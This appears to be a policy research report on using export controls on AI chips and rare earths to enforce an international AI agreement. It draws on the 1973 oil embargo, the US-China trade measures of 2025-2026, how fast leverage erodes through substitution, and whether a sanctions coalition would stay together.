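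Others think each side deterred the other. None of the most drastic threats of October 2025 (the 100 percent tariff, the ban on critical software and the 0.1 percent rule) took effect. Even the tariff proposed in November 2026 stays within a limit that the two presidents had agreed on, according to The Standard. Deterrence explains why the two governments stopped short of a complete break in trade, but not why Washington issued the chip rule three days before a summit. That rule threatens a third of the computing power that China can use to train its best models.

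The chip rule is the best evidence for the view that Washington can still act, because the United States broke the tacit bargain, China threatened countermeasures, and the minerals kept flowing. But American officials probably had not calculated that Beijing would hold back. Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, attributes the rule to the scandal over Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Beijing also has reasons to wait that have little to do with fear of the United States. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by NDTV, thinks it would rather negotiate with Trump's friendlier advisers before the December summit in Miami. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group says in The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026) that Xi wants stable relations before the Communist Party congress in October 2027.

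The retreat reading fits the measures of 2025 best, and mutual deterrence fits the most extreme threats. It is too early to say whether the chip rule shows that Washington is free to act. China's suspensions expire on January 10 and January 27, before the rule's 90-day grace period ends, so Beijing can still try to exchange minerals for lenient enforcement. If the Commerce Department refuses licenses in February and magnet shipments continue, there will be a much stronger case that Washington can act.

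The exchange is less encouraging about using export controls to enforce an AI agreement. Each government used its penalties mainly to get the other's lifted, and this worked fairly well. Soybean purchases were among the few concessions that went beyond the trade restrictions. If the United States cut off design software because China had refused an inspection, and China responded by withholding magnets, the two might well restore both supplies within a couple of months, judging by the summer of 2025, without China allowing the inspection.

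## What the Arab oil producers gained and lost by their embargo of 1973

In October 1973 the Arab oil producers withheld oil to change other countries' policies toward Israel. This was closer to enforcing an agreement than what the United States and China did in 2025, when they withheld scarce goods mainly to regain access to other scarce goods. Every industrial economy needed oil, and many of the producers could afford to forgo sales for a while. The embargo made the producers rich, but the target countries gave them little beyond statements.

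### An embargo, a production cut and a price rise

Accounts of "the oil embargo" often combine three separate actions. The Arab producers stopped selling oil to a few named countries. Most of them also cut their total exports, so that those countries could not buy Arab oil from someone else. Meanwhile the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which included non-Arab members such as Iran, Nigeria and Venezuela, raised its prices. Licklider (1988) points out in *The Power of Oil* that only Arab states joined the embargo and the cuts, and that only these two measures had an explicit political aim. The Arab producers wanted Israel to return the territory it had captured in 1967, grant the Palestinians their "legitimate rights" and accept a change in the status of Jerusalem.

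| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6, 1973 | Egypt and Syria attack Israel |
| October 17 | Arab oil ministers cut exports by 5 percent and recommend an embargo on Israel's allies |
| October 19–20 | President Nixon asks Congress for $2.2 billion in aid for Israel. Libya stops selling oil to the United States, and the other Arab exporters follow |
| November 6 | The European Community and Japan issue statements closer to the Arab position |
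| November 18 | The producers cancel December's cut for the Community's members, except the Netherlands |
| December 9 | The oil ministers reduce their demand to a timetable for Israeli withdrawal |
| January 1, 1974 | The Persian Gulf producers double the price of oil |
| January 18 | Israel agrees to withdraw from parts of the Sinai |
| March | The producers lift the embargo on the United States |
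| May | Israel and Syria agree to separate their forces |

The October dates come from the Center for Israel Education's *October 17, 1973*, which also lists the Netherlands, Portugal, South Africa and Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) as targets. The producers had planned to cut exports by another 5 percent every month until Israel met their demands. A year of these cuts would have roughly halved their exports, but they abandoned the schedule after about two months.

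### Why the embargo leaked and the cuts did not

Oil from one country can often replace oil from another, so the oil companies sent Arab oil to permitted destinations and non-Arab oil to the embargoed ones. According to the journalist Anthony Sampson, Shell's board adopted a principle of "equal misery", under which every customer would bear a similar share of the shortage. Shell tripled its deliveries to the Netherlands from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran. The Dutch ended up no shorter of oil than the average country. A Harvard professor who later studied the companies' conduct in the Netherlands concluded that they had "lived up to the letter of the embargo, but frustrated the intent."

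Some Arab oil may have reached the United States directly. An oilman quoted in Time's *SUPPLY* said that a tanker could leave Libya for a permitted port, switch its papers and go anywhere, and an independent oil producer in Houston told of ships transferring crude to one another at sea. These were only stories, but the Arab governments would have struggled to disprove them, since they couldn't follow every barrel. They may also have been willing to overlook some evasion when it suited them. Time's *EUROPE* suggested that they singled out the Dutch because Rotterdam supplied much of northern Europe. This let them threaten the whole region while officially punishing one country.

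Rerouting shipments could not make up for the cuts in production. The economist James Hamilton calculates that Arab production in November was 4.4 million barrels a day lower than in September, a loss equal to 7.5 percent of world output. Increased production in Iran and elsewhere made up only a small part of it. The price of oil rose from $2.90 a barrel before the embargo to $11.65 in January 1974, according to Federal Reserve figures in Scholastic Upfront's *Oil Shock*. Buyers everywhere paid more, even in Britain, which the producers had classified as friendly.

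In the United States, the most visible effect was the line of cars outside gas stations. Hamilton cites an estimate that waiting added 12 percent to the cost of gasoline for city drivers in December 1973 and 50 percent in March 1974. But more than 1,000 stations had already closed for lack of gasoline by June 1973, four months before the embargo. Resources' *Forty Years Later* blames much of the shortage on American price controls, which kept domestic producers from earning the higher price of imported oil and so gave them less reason to drill. A Phillips Petroleum spokesman quoted in Time's *SUPPLY* said that several large companies were also holding back imports because federal rules made them share crude with competitors. These price controls and sharing rules made a fairly weak embargo more painful for American drivers.

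### How much of the damage the producers caused

A fourfold price rise is surprisingly large for a 7.5 percent loss of supply. The simple price formula used earlier for lost suppliers gives a rise of only about 17 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. The elasticity would have to be below 0.06 for the price to quadruple, meaning that buyers hardly reduced their purchases however much oil cost. Either oil users were that inflexible, or something else was also pushing the price up.

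*Oil and the Macroeconomy Since the 1970s* (Barsky and Kilian, 2004) attributes the rise in oil prices mainly to a worldwide boom fed by loose monetary policy. Oil prices had adjusted slowly to this boom because of the way the industry set them, and then caught up all at once. The prices of some industrial commodities rose about as much, although nobody had embargoed them. On this account, the producers imposed their embargo when the market would have supported a much higher price anyway.

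Hamilton agrees that the wider economy mattered, but he asks why only the Arab producers cut output if the reasons were economic. Iran faced the same market and raised its output. He notes that the most militant Arab states seemed to lead the embargo, and that some of them had no oil to sell. He concludes that the timing and size of the cuts were closely related to the war. This is a good answer to the claim that the cuts were purely commercial, though it doesn't show that the cuts account for most of the price rise.

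The two sides also disagree about the U.S. recession that began in November 1973. In Econbrowser's *Oil shocks and economic recessions* (2011), Hamilton reports that 11 of 12 episodes of rising oil prices accompanied a U.S. recession, too many to be a coincidence. Barsky and Kilian reply that the Federal Reserve had begun tightening monetary policy eight months before the embargo and that car sales had peaked nearly a year before the war. They also put oil's share of the cost of output at 4 percent or less, which makes a large direct effect unlikely.

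Inflation is similarly hard to attribute to the embargo. It rose from 3.4 percent in 1972 to 12.3 percent in 1974, according to Al Jazeera's *How does the current global oil crisis compare with the 1973 oil* (2026), but the largest monthly jump in consumer prices came in August 1973, before the embargo began that October.

A government hoping to repeat the producers' success would therefore need a market where supply was already tight. The market for AI processors appears to be one, since TSMC's largest customers are asking it for more capacity than it has.

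### What the targets conceded

Licklider compared the Netherlands, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. He chose countries that differed in their dependence on Middle Eastern oil and in how the producers had treated them. For each, he traced policy toward the Arab-Israeli conflict from 1967 to 1982, partly through interviews with officials, and considered whether something other than oil could explain the changes.

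The Dutch government had condemned the attack on Israel, and its ministers had attended pro-Israel rallies. After the embargo began, the other members of the European Community refused to share their oil with the Dutch. The Community issued a statement on November 6 calling on Israel to end its occupation of territory it had taken in 1967 and to respect the Palestinians' legitimate rights. The Dutch signed it, but the embargo on them continued. They made no further concessions, and their neighbors became more helpful after the Dutch threatened to stop exporting natural gas.

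Licklider thinks the Netherlands would almost certainly have changed its position anyway, since its foreign minister had recommended almost the same policy in 1972. But the Dutch public and the US government thought the producers had forced the change. Japan's release of the Chinese captain in 2010 was also a small concession that looked like a surrender.

Japan was the most exposed target, because imported oil supplied about 71 percent of its energy in 1970. The producers apparently asked it to break diplomatic relations with Israel, end all trade with it, give the Arab states military aid and press Washington to change its policy. On November 22 Japan called for Israel to leave all the territory it had taken in 1967 and threatened to "reconsider" its policy toward Israel. It also promised Middle Eastern countries aid worth up to $3.3 billion, though it seems not to have kept many of these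 promises. Japan met none of the four demands, but the producers classified it as friendly on December 25.

Drezner's model predicts significant concessions from Japan, larger than those it made, because Japan expected few disputes with the Arab states and stood to lose far more than they did. But a break with Israel would have angered the United States, on which Japan depended for its defense. The model compares only the sender and the target, so it leaves out the harm that conceding might do to the target's relations with a third country.

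The most practical concession was European governments' refusal to let American planes use their bases to resupply Israel. Licklider considers this the only short-term change that may have been more than rhetoric.

The United States was the only target of the embargo that might have been able to change Israel's position. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger spent months negotiating between Israel and its neighbors and arranged the Sinai withdrawal in January 1974. According to a historical note by the U.S. State Department, the prospect of a settlement between Israel and Syria was then enough to persuade the producers to lift the embargo. Israel still held most of the disputed territory, and the status of the Palestinians and of Jerusalem had not changed.

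Some scholars count this as a success for the producers, because Washington had made little effort to mediate before the war. Licklider disagrees, arguing that the United States had decided the substance of its policy long before 1973 and that Kissinger worried more about Soviet involvement than about oil. The war alone would probably have led him to mediate. The embargo may have made him hurry, but the producers ended it without getting what they had demanded.

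Licklider also explains why so much economic fear produced so little political change. No prominent politician in the five countries switched sides during the crisis, and no significant party attacked its government for handling it badly. Business groups asked for a more pro-Arab policy and mostly failed to get it. Elections were not close, and the worst uncertainty lasted only about two months. Canada spent at least one of those months trying to find out whether it was on the embargo list, so it had little basis for deciding what to concede.

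### What the producers gained

The producers' clearest gain was money. A country that sold a quarter less oil at four times the price would have tripled its revenue. Carter's grain embargo was expensive for the United States, but the Arab producers could punish their customers at a profit. That profit made the production cuts easy to carry out, but it also gave the producers less reason to hold out for their political demands. Barsky and Kilian argue that once the price had risen, the producers quietly dropped those demands along with the embargo.

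The money later brought some influence. All five countries moved closer to the Palestinian position over the following years, but hardly any of the Dutch, Canadian and American officials and experts Licklider interviewed thought fear of another cut-off had been important. Newly rich Arab states had become valuable customers, and governments did not want to offend them. In the long run, however, high prices encouraged production elsewhere and reduced OPEC's market share, as the Reuters analyst John Kemp notes.

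### How oil differs from chips and rare earths

| | Oil in 1973 | AI chips | Refined rare earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeability | High between cargoes and between suppliers | High between chips of the same model, low between makers | High, if another refinery exists |
| Stockpiles | Bulky and soon burned | Go out of date, but installed chips keep working | Small enough to store easily |
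| Other suppliers | Iran, Nigeria, Venezuela and others | Almost none outside TSMC for leading-edge chips | Few refineries outside China |
| Tracking of end users | Very difficult once a tanker had sailed | Possible for each chip, harder for rented computing | Licenses identify the first buyer but may miss resale |
| Supplier's need for the revenue | High, but the price rise more than replaced lost sales | High for companies, low for governments | Low for China as a whole |

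The Netherlands survived the embargo because it could replace Arab oil with Nigerian oil. A country cut off from Nvidia's chips has no equally good supplier, so a chip ban should be harder to escape. But the country can still get the same chips through a third country, and renting computing power is easier than diverting a tanker because no goods have to be shipped. Governments also have more control over the companies involved than they did in 1973. Shell and the big American oil companies had their headquarters outside the Arab world and could frustrate the producers' orders, while Nvidia is subject to American law and TSMC has followed American export rules. Washington has much less control over a reseller in Southeast Asia.

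Rare earths are closer to oil, because a trader in Japan can resell Chinese dysprosium to an American magnet factory. China could prevent this as the Arab producers did, by selling less to everyone, which was the more effective half of their strategy. Its licensing rules of April 2025 had some of this effect, stopping car production in both Japan and the United States. China would have to accept that a general cut harms countries it wants as friends, as the Arab production cuts harmed Britain. The United States could not sensibly do the same with AI chips, because American companies would be among the first to run short.

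An oil shortage also does harm faster than a chip shortage. Without fuel, cars stop within days, which is why governments came close to panic in November 1973. A data center without new chips keeps running, and its owner falls behind over months or years. Magnet shortages fall in between, since they have stopped factories within weeks but left finished cars running. A chip ban would therefore give its target more time to adapt, and the sender would have to maintain it for much longer than the Arab producers maintained their embargo.

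The profit motive doesn't carry over well to AI supply chains either. The United States would gain no windfall by withholding chips from China, although Nvidia could probably sell many of them elsewhere while supply is tight. China might get higher prices for rare earths, as it did after cutting its quotas in 2010, but the market is too small for this to matter much to Beijing. Sanctions therefore wouldn't enrich either government enough to make it drop its demands. But a government might drop them in return for a trade concession, as the ZTE case showed.

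The embargo's political results are more relevant to an AI agreement than the economics of oil, because they depended on how the target governments made decisions. Those governments changed their statements much more readily than their policies. A state accused of a secret training run could similarly promise more openness and keep training, so a state imposing sanctions would do better to demand something it could check, such as access to a particular building by a certain date.

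The 1973 embargo also offers little evidence that pressure through third countries works. China might withhold magnets from Japan and Europe so that they would press Washington to stop an American violation. The Arab producers tried the same thing with oil, and Kissinger does not seem to have found Japan's pressure significant.

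## How long control of a scarce input gives leverage

The Arab embargo on the United States ended after about five months, before drivers had replaced many cars or oil companies had opened many new fields. A penalty for breaking an AI agreement might have to last for years. The target would use that time to replace the lost supply by drawing on stockpiles, finding new suppliers, switching materials, redesigning products or recycling. This substitution would weaken the penalty even if the sender remained determined to enforce it.

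### How erosion weakens deterrence

In the earlier example, the target gave each year 0.9 of the weight of the year before, so a penalty of 10 a year added up to 90, enough to deter a violation worth 50. Now suppose substitution reduces the harm by 20 percent a year, so the losses are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on. Each year's loss then counts for 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the previous year's. The first year's loss counts as 9 when the target decides, so the total is 9/(1−0.72), or about 32. That is less than 50, so the violation becomes worthwhile.

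| Erosion per year | Time until the penalty halves | Total value of a penalty that starts at 10 | Starting penalty needed to deter a violation worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 90 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 62 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 47 | 10.6 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 32 | 15.6 |
| 50% | 1 year | 16 | 30.6 |

A penalty that starts at 10 won't deter this violation if it erodes by more than about 9 percent a year. The sender could start with a harsher penalty, but that would make the threat less credible and usually cost the sender more.

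Real penalties rarely shrink at a steady rate, because the most effective substitutes take the longest to arrive. If the penalty stayed at full strength for five years and then shrank by 20 percent a year, it would be worth about 52, just enough to deter the violation.

### The stages of substitution

| Stage | Rough time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | Help at once, last from weeks to about two years | Huawei's store of chips made by TSMC |
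| Rerouting and smuggling | Weeks to months | Nigerian oil for the Netherlands |
| Thrift and redesign | Months to several years | Magnets with less dysprosium |
| Recycling | Months to years, if prices justify it | Waste from grinding magnets |
| New mines, wells and plants | Two to ten years | North Sea oil, rare earth refining in Malaysia |
| New know-how | Ten years or more | China's work on advanced lithography |

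These times are approximate, and the stages overlap. The early stages mostly give a buyer time to complete the later ones. A buyer that has six months of stock and needs six years to build a refinery still faces a long shortage.

### Oil after 1973

Oil users had an advantage because companies already knew where to find more oil. Companies had discovered Alaska's largest field in 1968 and several big North Sea fields by 1971, and the high prices after 1973 made these expensive fields more attractive to develop. North Sea oil reached Britain in 1975, and the Alaskan pipeline opened in 1977.

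Conservation took about as long. A 1975 American law required carmakers to roughly double the average fuel economy of new cars by 1985, and power companies in many countries replaced oil with coal and nuclear energy. To prepare for the next interruption, the United States created its Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975, and members of the new International Energy Agency agreed to hold emergency stocks, eventually equal to 90 days of net imports.

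OPEC's share of world oil production fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third in 1985. Saudi Arabia had cut its output by more than half to support the price, and when it gave up and pumped more, the price roughly halved in 1986. The producers' power lasted about twelve years, and buyers finished adjusting only after a second price shock, which followed the Iranian revolution of 1979. By the calculation above, that is long enough for a penalty to deter, although the Arab producers had dropped their political demands long before their power ended.

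### Rare earths after 2010

In *Market structure and economic sanctions*, Gholz and Hughes (2021) studied China's halt in rare earth shipments to Japan because it looked like an ideal case for a sanction, with one dominant supplier and a buyer that seemed to need the shipments badly. They found that Japan adjusted well enough to avoid most of the harm. Magnet makers learned to use less dysprosium. The Japanese company Santoku had stored a year's supply of grinding waste that it could recycle if prices rose far enough. Its customers asked it to store a second year's supply instead of using the first, so the shortage was evidently tolerable. Japanese demand for some rare earths never recovered.

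But the halt lasted only about two months, so it tested stockpiles and smuggling more than new supply. Building new supply went much less smoothly. In 2011 Japan's state resources agency and the trading company Sojitz provided about $250 million to Lynas, an Australian mining company building a refinery in Malaysia, but prices had collapsed by the time the refinery was running. Molycorp, which had reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas survived partly because its Japanese lenders eased their terms.

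These efforts reduced China's share of rare earth mining but barely reduced its share of refining. China mined about 97 percent of the world's rare earths in 2010. By 2024 it mined 61 percent but still refined about 91 percent. Under the price formula that Bolhuis and colleagues use, with a one-year elasticity of 1.5, losing all Chinese ore would have raised the price about tenfold in 2010 and would nearly double it now. Losing all Chinese refining would still raise it fivefold.

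The magnet shortage of 2025 showed how much leverage China had kept through heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, which make up a small part of most ores and which few plants outside China can separate. European car suppliers were still complaining of unpredictable approvals in the second half of that year, according to S&P Global's *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns* (2026). Light rare earths seem to give China less leverage. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute told S&P Global that he did not believe there was a shortage outside China of neodymium, the main rare earth in magnets, although the White House listed it in May 2026 among the materials in short supply.

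### Claims of rapid independence from China

President Trump promised a much faster adjustment on November 17, 2026, when he said of China's rare earth production, "We're gonna catch them within 10 months, they say." *Trump Says US Rare Earths Production Will Match China's Within 10 Months* (McLaughlin, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the United States would have everything it needed by then. *Holen China in zehn Monaten ein* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that he did not say which countries' production he was counting.

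The United States cannot realistically match China's rare earth production in less than a year. China produced 270,000 tons in 2025 and the United States produced 50,000, according to US Geological Survey figures in 观察者网's *特朗普声称：美稀土产量将在10个月内追平中国* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNN. American mines would have to produce more than five times as much. Even matching China's mine output would leave intact its control of refining and its share of magnet production, which McLaughlin puts at about 95 percent.

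The stated start dates don't fit even the more modest goal of having "everything we need," which is more modest because the United States uses far fewer magnets than China makes. The ten months end in September 2027, but MP Materials, which now runs Mountain Pass, expects to open its second magnet plant in 2028. An automated digest of Caixin Global's *China-U.S. Rare Earth Truce Buys Time as Washington Hunts New Supply Chains* (2025) gives the plant's planned capacity as 10,000 tons a year.

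According to the digest, Lynas began producing the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in 2025, fourteen years after Japan's investment, and planned to separate yttrium and samarium by 2026. These projects could supply weapons makers and other priority users well before they supplied ordinary industry. That would weaken a Chinese threat against the American military sooner than one against data centers, whose operators need large numbers of fans and pumps.

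McLaughlin quotes Jack Lifton of the Critical Minerals Institute, who argues that money alone cannot reproduce in a few years an industrial system that took decades to develop. The record so far supports him. In 2010, Congress's auditing office warned that rebuilding an American supply chain might take up to 15 years, according to Gizmodo's *How China's Rare Earth Weapon Went From Boom to Bust*. Fifteen years later, in 2025, factories were again closing for lack of Chinese magnets.

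### Chinese chipmaking since 2022

China has moved through the same stages since the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, beginning with stockpiling. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies (the silicon pieces that carry a chip's circuits) from TSMC, in violation of export controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* credits this "die bank" with sustaining Huawei's AI chip production through 2024 and 2025. Huawei also stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects the company to use up the last of these supplies in 2026.

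Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought finished chips into China through 2025 with computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s, roughly a third of the country's total. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The investment bank Jefferies puts the number of diverted chips at no more than 240,000, according to Business Today.

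Trade records offer some independent support for a large figure. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Enforcement tends to come late. In October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of a California server company over more than $300 million of equipment that had allegedly gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, investigators in such cases reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterward.

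Chinese companies also rented computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The November 2026 rule on remote access may prevent that growth. Rented computing is fast and cheap to arrange, but a government can end it much more easily than it can recover smuggled chips.

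More efficient models and redesigned chips have also helped Chinese companies cope with shortages. The researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in written testimony that scarce computing had led Chinese companies to concentrate on efficient models. Huawei designed one version of its Ascend 950 processor to use slower memory that China makes in quantity. Epoch AI explains that this version handles the first stage of answering a request, when a model reads the user's text, because that stage depends less on memory speed. Huawei saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for a second version.

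New domestic production is the stage that would end American leverage. TrendForce (2026) expects domestic suppliers to take nearly 90 percent of China's market for high-end AI chips this year, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. These estimates are compatible because the first measures share of the Chinese market and the second compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's.

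Both figures can be right, because once a market has lost its main foreign supplier, a domestic company can dominate it without meeting demand. Huawei's chairman concedes that the company cannot satisfy Chinese customers, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Huawei has raised the price of its better Ascend 950 by 60 percent, and leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei chips in 2027, which will be an important test of those chips.

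| Measure | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Equivalent in H100 chips | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Best chip's 8-bit speed compared with an H100 | About half | Several times faster |

CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) identifies memory production and lithography as the two hardest bottlenecks, and they are loosening at very different speeds. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same two years, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times, partly because TSMC's processes keep improving. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output of computing power would therefore still be around 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. Epoch AI doubts that China will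 produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei will produce 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, even on generous assumptions about its production. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a similar estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026. Both publications argue for American restrictions, but Epoch AI, which concentrates on measurement, reaches much the same result.

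The best argument that this leverage is short-lived is historical. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little evidence that performance gaps created by export controls last long. But it also cites a forecast that Huawei's production will fall from 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2 percent in 2027. Export controls may well speed up Chinese chipmaking while Nvidia advances even faster.

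### Falling behind while gaining independence

American leverage has eroded more if China wants chips to exceed a fixed limit in an agreement than if it wants to match American AI companies. China can already make a large number of chips at home, but the gap in total computing power between it and those companies is growing.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. One percent of Huawei's 2026 output, equivalent to 8,800 H100 chips, could reach that limit in about a week, even at a fifth of its rated 16-bit speed. Withholding chips could not prevent a violation of that size, but it could punish one, because China would lose the computing power it needed for everything else.

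That punishment would at first grow with time, because AI chips usually last only a few years, as Scher and colleagues note. If the gap in chip production lasts until 2030 or later, as Epoch AI expects, the penalty might stay at full strength for roughly the five years that deterrence required in the example above. Leverage from refined rare earths might last as long for a different reason. Although refining technology changes slowly, new refineries are slow to build and easy to bankrupt.

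### Whether using leverage destroys it

When a state withholds an input, every buyer has a reason to replace it. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* finds that China's 2010 rare earth restrictions led to technological improvements in the foreign industries that used these metals, possibly large enough to leave those industries better off than before. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) associates American export controls with faster Chinese chip production, though China had made chips a priority long before 2022.

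The sender can sometimes regain its leverage by resuming sales, because the resulting low prices can bankrupt new competitors such as Molycorp. Other suppliers may then survive only if a government keeps supporting them, as Japan did with Lynas.

The United States has had less success with this approach. Supporters of selling the H200 to China hope it will keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, but Beijing has blocked most of the imports. According to ServerNews, Huawei's chairman explains this by saying that Chinese chips are slower but nobody abroad can cut them off. Cheap supplies may not sway a government that already sees dependence as a danger.

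A threat can have the same effect before anyone carries it out. If an AI agreement listed its penalties, every member would know what to stockpile. A government planning a secret training run could first spend two years buying chips and magnets, which would weaken the penalty before the violation began. Inspectors could watch for such purchases, but a sensible government would also stockpile if it merely distrusted the other members.

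### Whether a two-year hold could be enough

If AI progresses quickly, the slow erosion of leverage might not matter. If the next two years decided which country led in AI, a sanctioning state would need leverage only for those two years. Withholding chips can delay a rival by about that long. A report summarized by TrendForce estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would advance its computing capacity by at least two to three years.

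But fast progress also makes a violation more valuable and gives the penalty less time to accumulate. In the example, a loss of 10 a year for two years is worth only 17. To deter a violation worth 50, the loss would have to be about 29 a year and start at once. A chip cut-off works too slowly for that, because a country that had gathered enough chips could finish a decisive training run before it missed the next shipment.

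Brief control of an input therefore gives more leverage against a state that still has to build its data centers than against one that is ready to train models. It could also tempt the state imposing sanctions to act early. If Washington expected to lose its leverage over chips by 2031, it would have a reason to punish a doubtful violation in 2028, while Beijing would have a reason to postpone a planned violation until it could make its own chips.

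## Whether a coalition against China would hold together

If Washington punished a suspected but unproven Chinese violation in 2028, it would need help from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where China could still look for machines, memory and processors. Those governments might share the American suspicion but prefer that someone else act on it. Kilcrease (2024), in *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity*, describes how Europe did not join the United States in restricting exports of satellite technology to China, and European firms helped China develop its own. The American restrictions cost U.S. companies sales and did China little harm.

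### Why each member gains by leaving

Suppose ten states are considering sanctions. Each state that joins gives up trade worth 5. It also makes China a little more likely to comply, which is worth 2 to each of the ten. If all ten join, each gains 20 and loses 5, so it comes out 15 ahead. But any one of them would do better to drop out, since it would lose 2 and save 5. If they all reason this way, nobody enforces the sanctions.

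China can make leaving the coalition more attractive. It could exempt a state that leaves from its counter-sanctions, or single out one member and inflict an extra 8 in damage on it. That member would now save 13 by leaving. The other nine would have to offer it 11 to stay, or a little over 1 each. They could easily afford this, but each would again prefer that the others paid.

The incentives are different when only a few states supply the input. Suppose three states make a certain chipmaking machine, and withholding it is worth 20 to each of them if all three do so and nothing if one sells. A state that leaves now saves 5 and loses 20, so it stays, and China would have to threaten it with more than 15 in damage to make it leave. A small group of indispensable suppliers is therefore more stable than a broad embargo like Carter's, but China also knows exactly which governments to press.

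Separate deals with China can gradually weaken a coalition even if no government decides to leave it. ECFR's *Band of brothers*, a commentary from a European think tank, appeared just after the British and Canadian prime ministers had both visited Beijing. Awarding one wind power contract to a Chinese company, or declining to tax Chinese electric cars, can look sensible in isolation. If many countries make such choices, non-Chinese producers lose the market they need to survive, and every government then has fewer alternatives to China in a dispute.

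Coalitions have lasted despite these incentives. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* credits Washington with keeping its allies in agreement on export controls throughout the Cold War. But those allies traded little with the Soviet bloc and relied on American troops, and Britain still abandoned the stricter rules for China in 1957.

### Two exercises from 2023

For its report on sanctioning China, CNAS (2023) ran a strategy game to explore how the United States, China and other international actors might use sanctions in the run-up to a conflict over Taiwan. The game built on the report's survey of three kinds of measure: denying China technology, embargoing commodities and materials, and pressuring its whole economy, mainly through its banks.

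CNAS concluded that limited sanctions were less likely to change Chinese policy, but that the United States and its partners might hesitate to risk severe ones. The players needed a broad coalition centered on the G7 to keep China from evading the sanctions or retaliating effectively. A threat of sanctions deters only if the coalition makes it together and well in advance, but governments have usually been willing to impose sanctions only once a crisis has begun. Even then, CNAS doubted that partners' sanctions would match American ones "in scope and severity", according to the trade newsletter WTTL.

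A separate exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that June shows in more detail how a coalition might form. Thirty experts played nearly a dozen countries over two days, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *2023 US-China Economic Conflict Simulation*. Gilboy and Heginbotham (2023), in *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China*, describe the game's three moves, each representing a year. In the opening scenario, China had begun imposing its own customs rules on Taiwan's trade.

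In the first year the United States raised tariffs and expanded financial sanctions, and China restricted exports of industrial materials, including chemicals for making medicines. American allies refused to recognize the customs rules but did not join the sanctions. In the second year Washington persuaded them to stop new investment in China. Beijing tried to win Europe over with trade incentives while hinting that it might support Russia's war in Ukraine. The Europeans reacted mainly to the hint and increased their support for Taiwan, while Japan banned exports of high-tech equipment to China.

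One of the most effective American moves was to offer allies better trade and investment terms while still pressing for sanctions. But the Chinese team also helped the coalition considerably by making a mistake over Ukraine that the real Chinese government might not make. Allies' delay in joining matters more for an AI agreement, because a three-month training run would be long finished if they took a year.

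### Which states might join

For *Whither the Coalition?* (2026), CNAS put a similar question to officials and experts. It interviewed people from Singapore, India, Germany and other parts of Europe, traveled to Singapore, Berlin and Brussels, and held roundtables in Washington and with participants in New Delhi. It tested three scenarios: much heavier Chinese harassment of Taiwan that harms nobody else, a short attack or embargo, and a full invasion lasting months. It assumed that the United States would lead and might go as far as sanctioning major Chinese banks.

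| Country | Why it might stay out | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Lives by trade and tries to balance the two powers | Help in enforcing American sanctions on trade and finance |
| India | Relies on Chinese imports and has few economic weapons against China | Diplomatic support in the Global South, factories for firms leaving China |
| Germany | Depends on exports to China and is preoccupied with Russia | Sanctions of its own |

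The researchers could not count on any of the three countries, even if the United States led. Singapore and Germany both sanctioned Russia over Ukraine, but China matters far more to their economies and can retaliate far harder. Support depended heavily on how the crisis began and quickly disappeared if Taiwan seemed to have started it. People in all three countries disliked the idea of imposing sanctions before China had acted, and they doubted the Trump administration's commitment to Taiwan.

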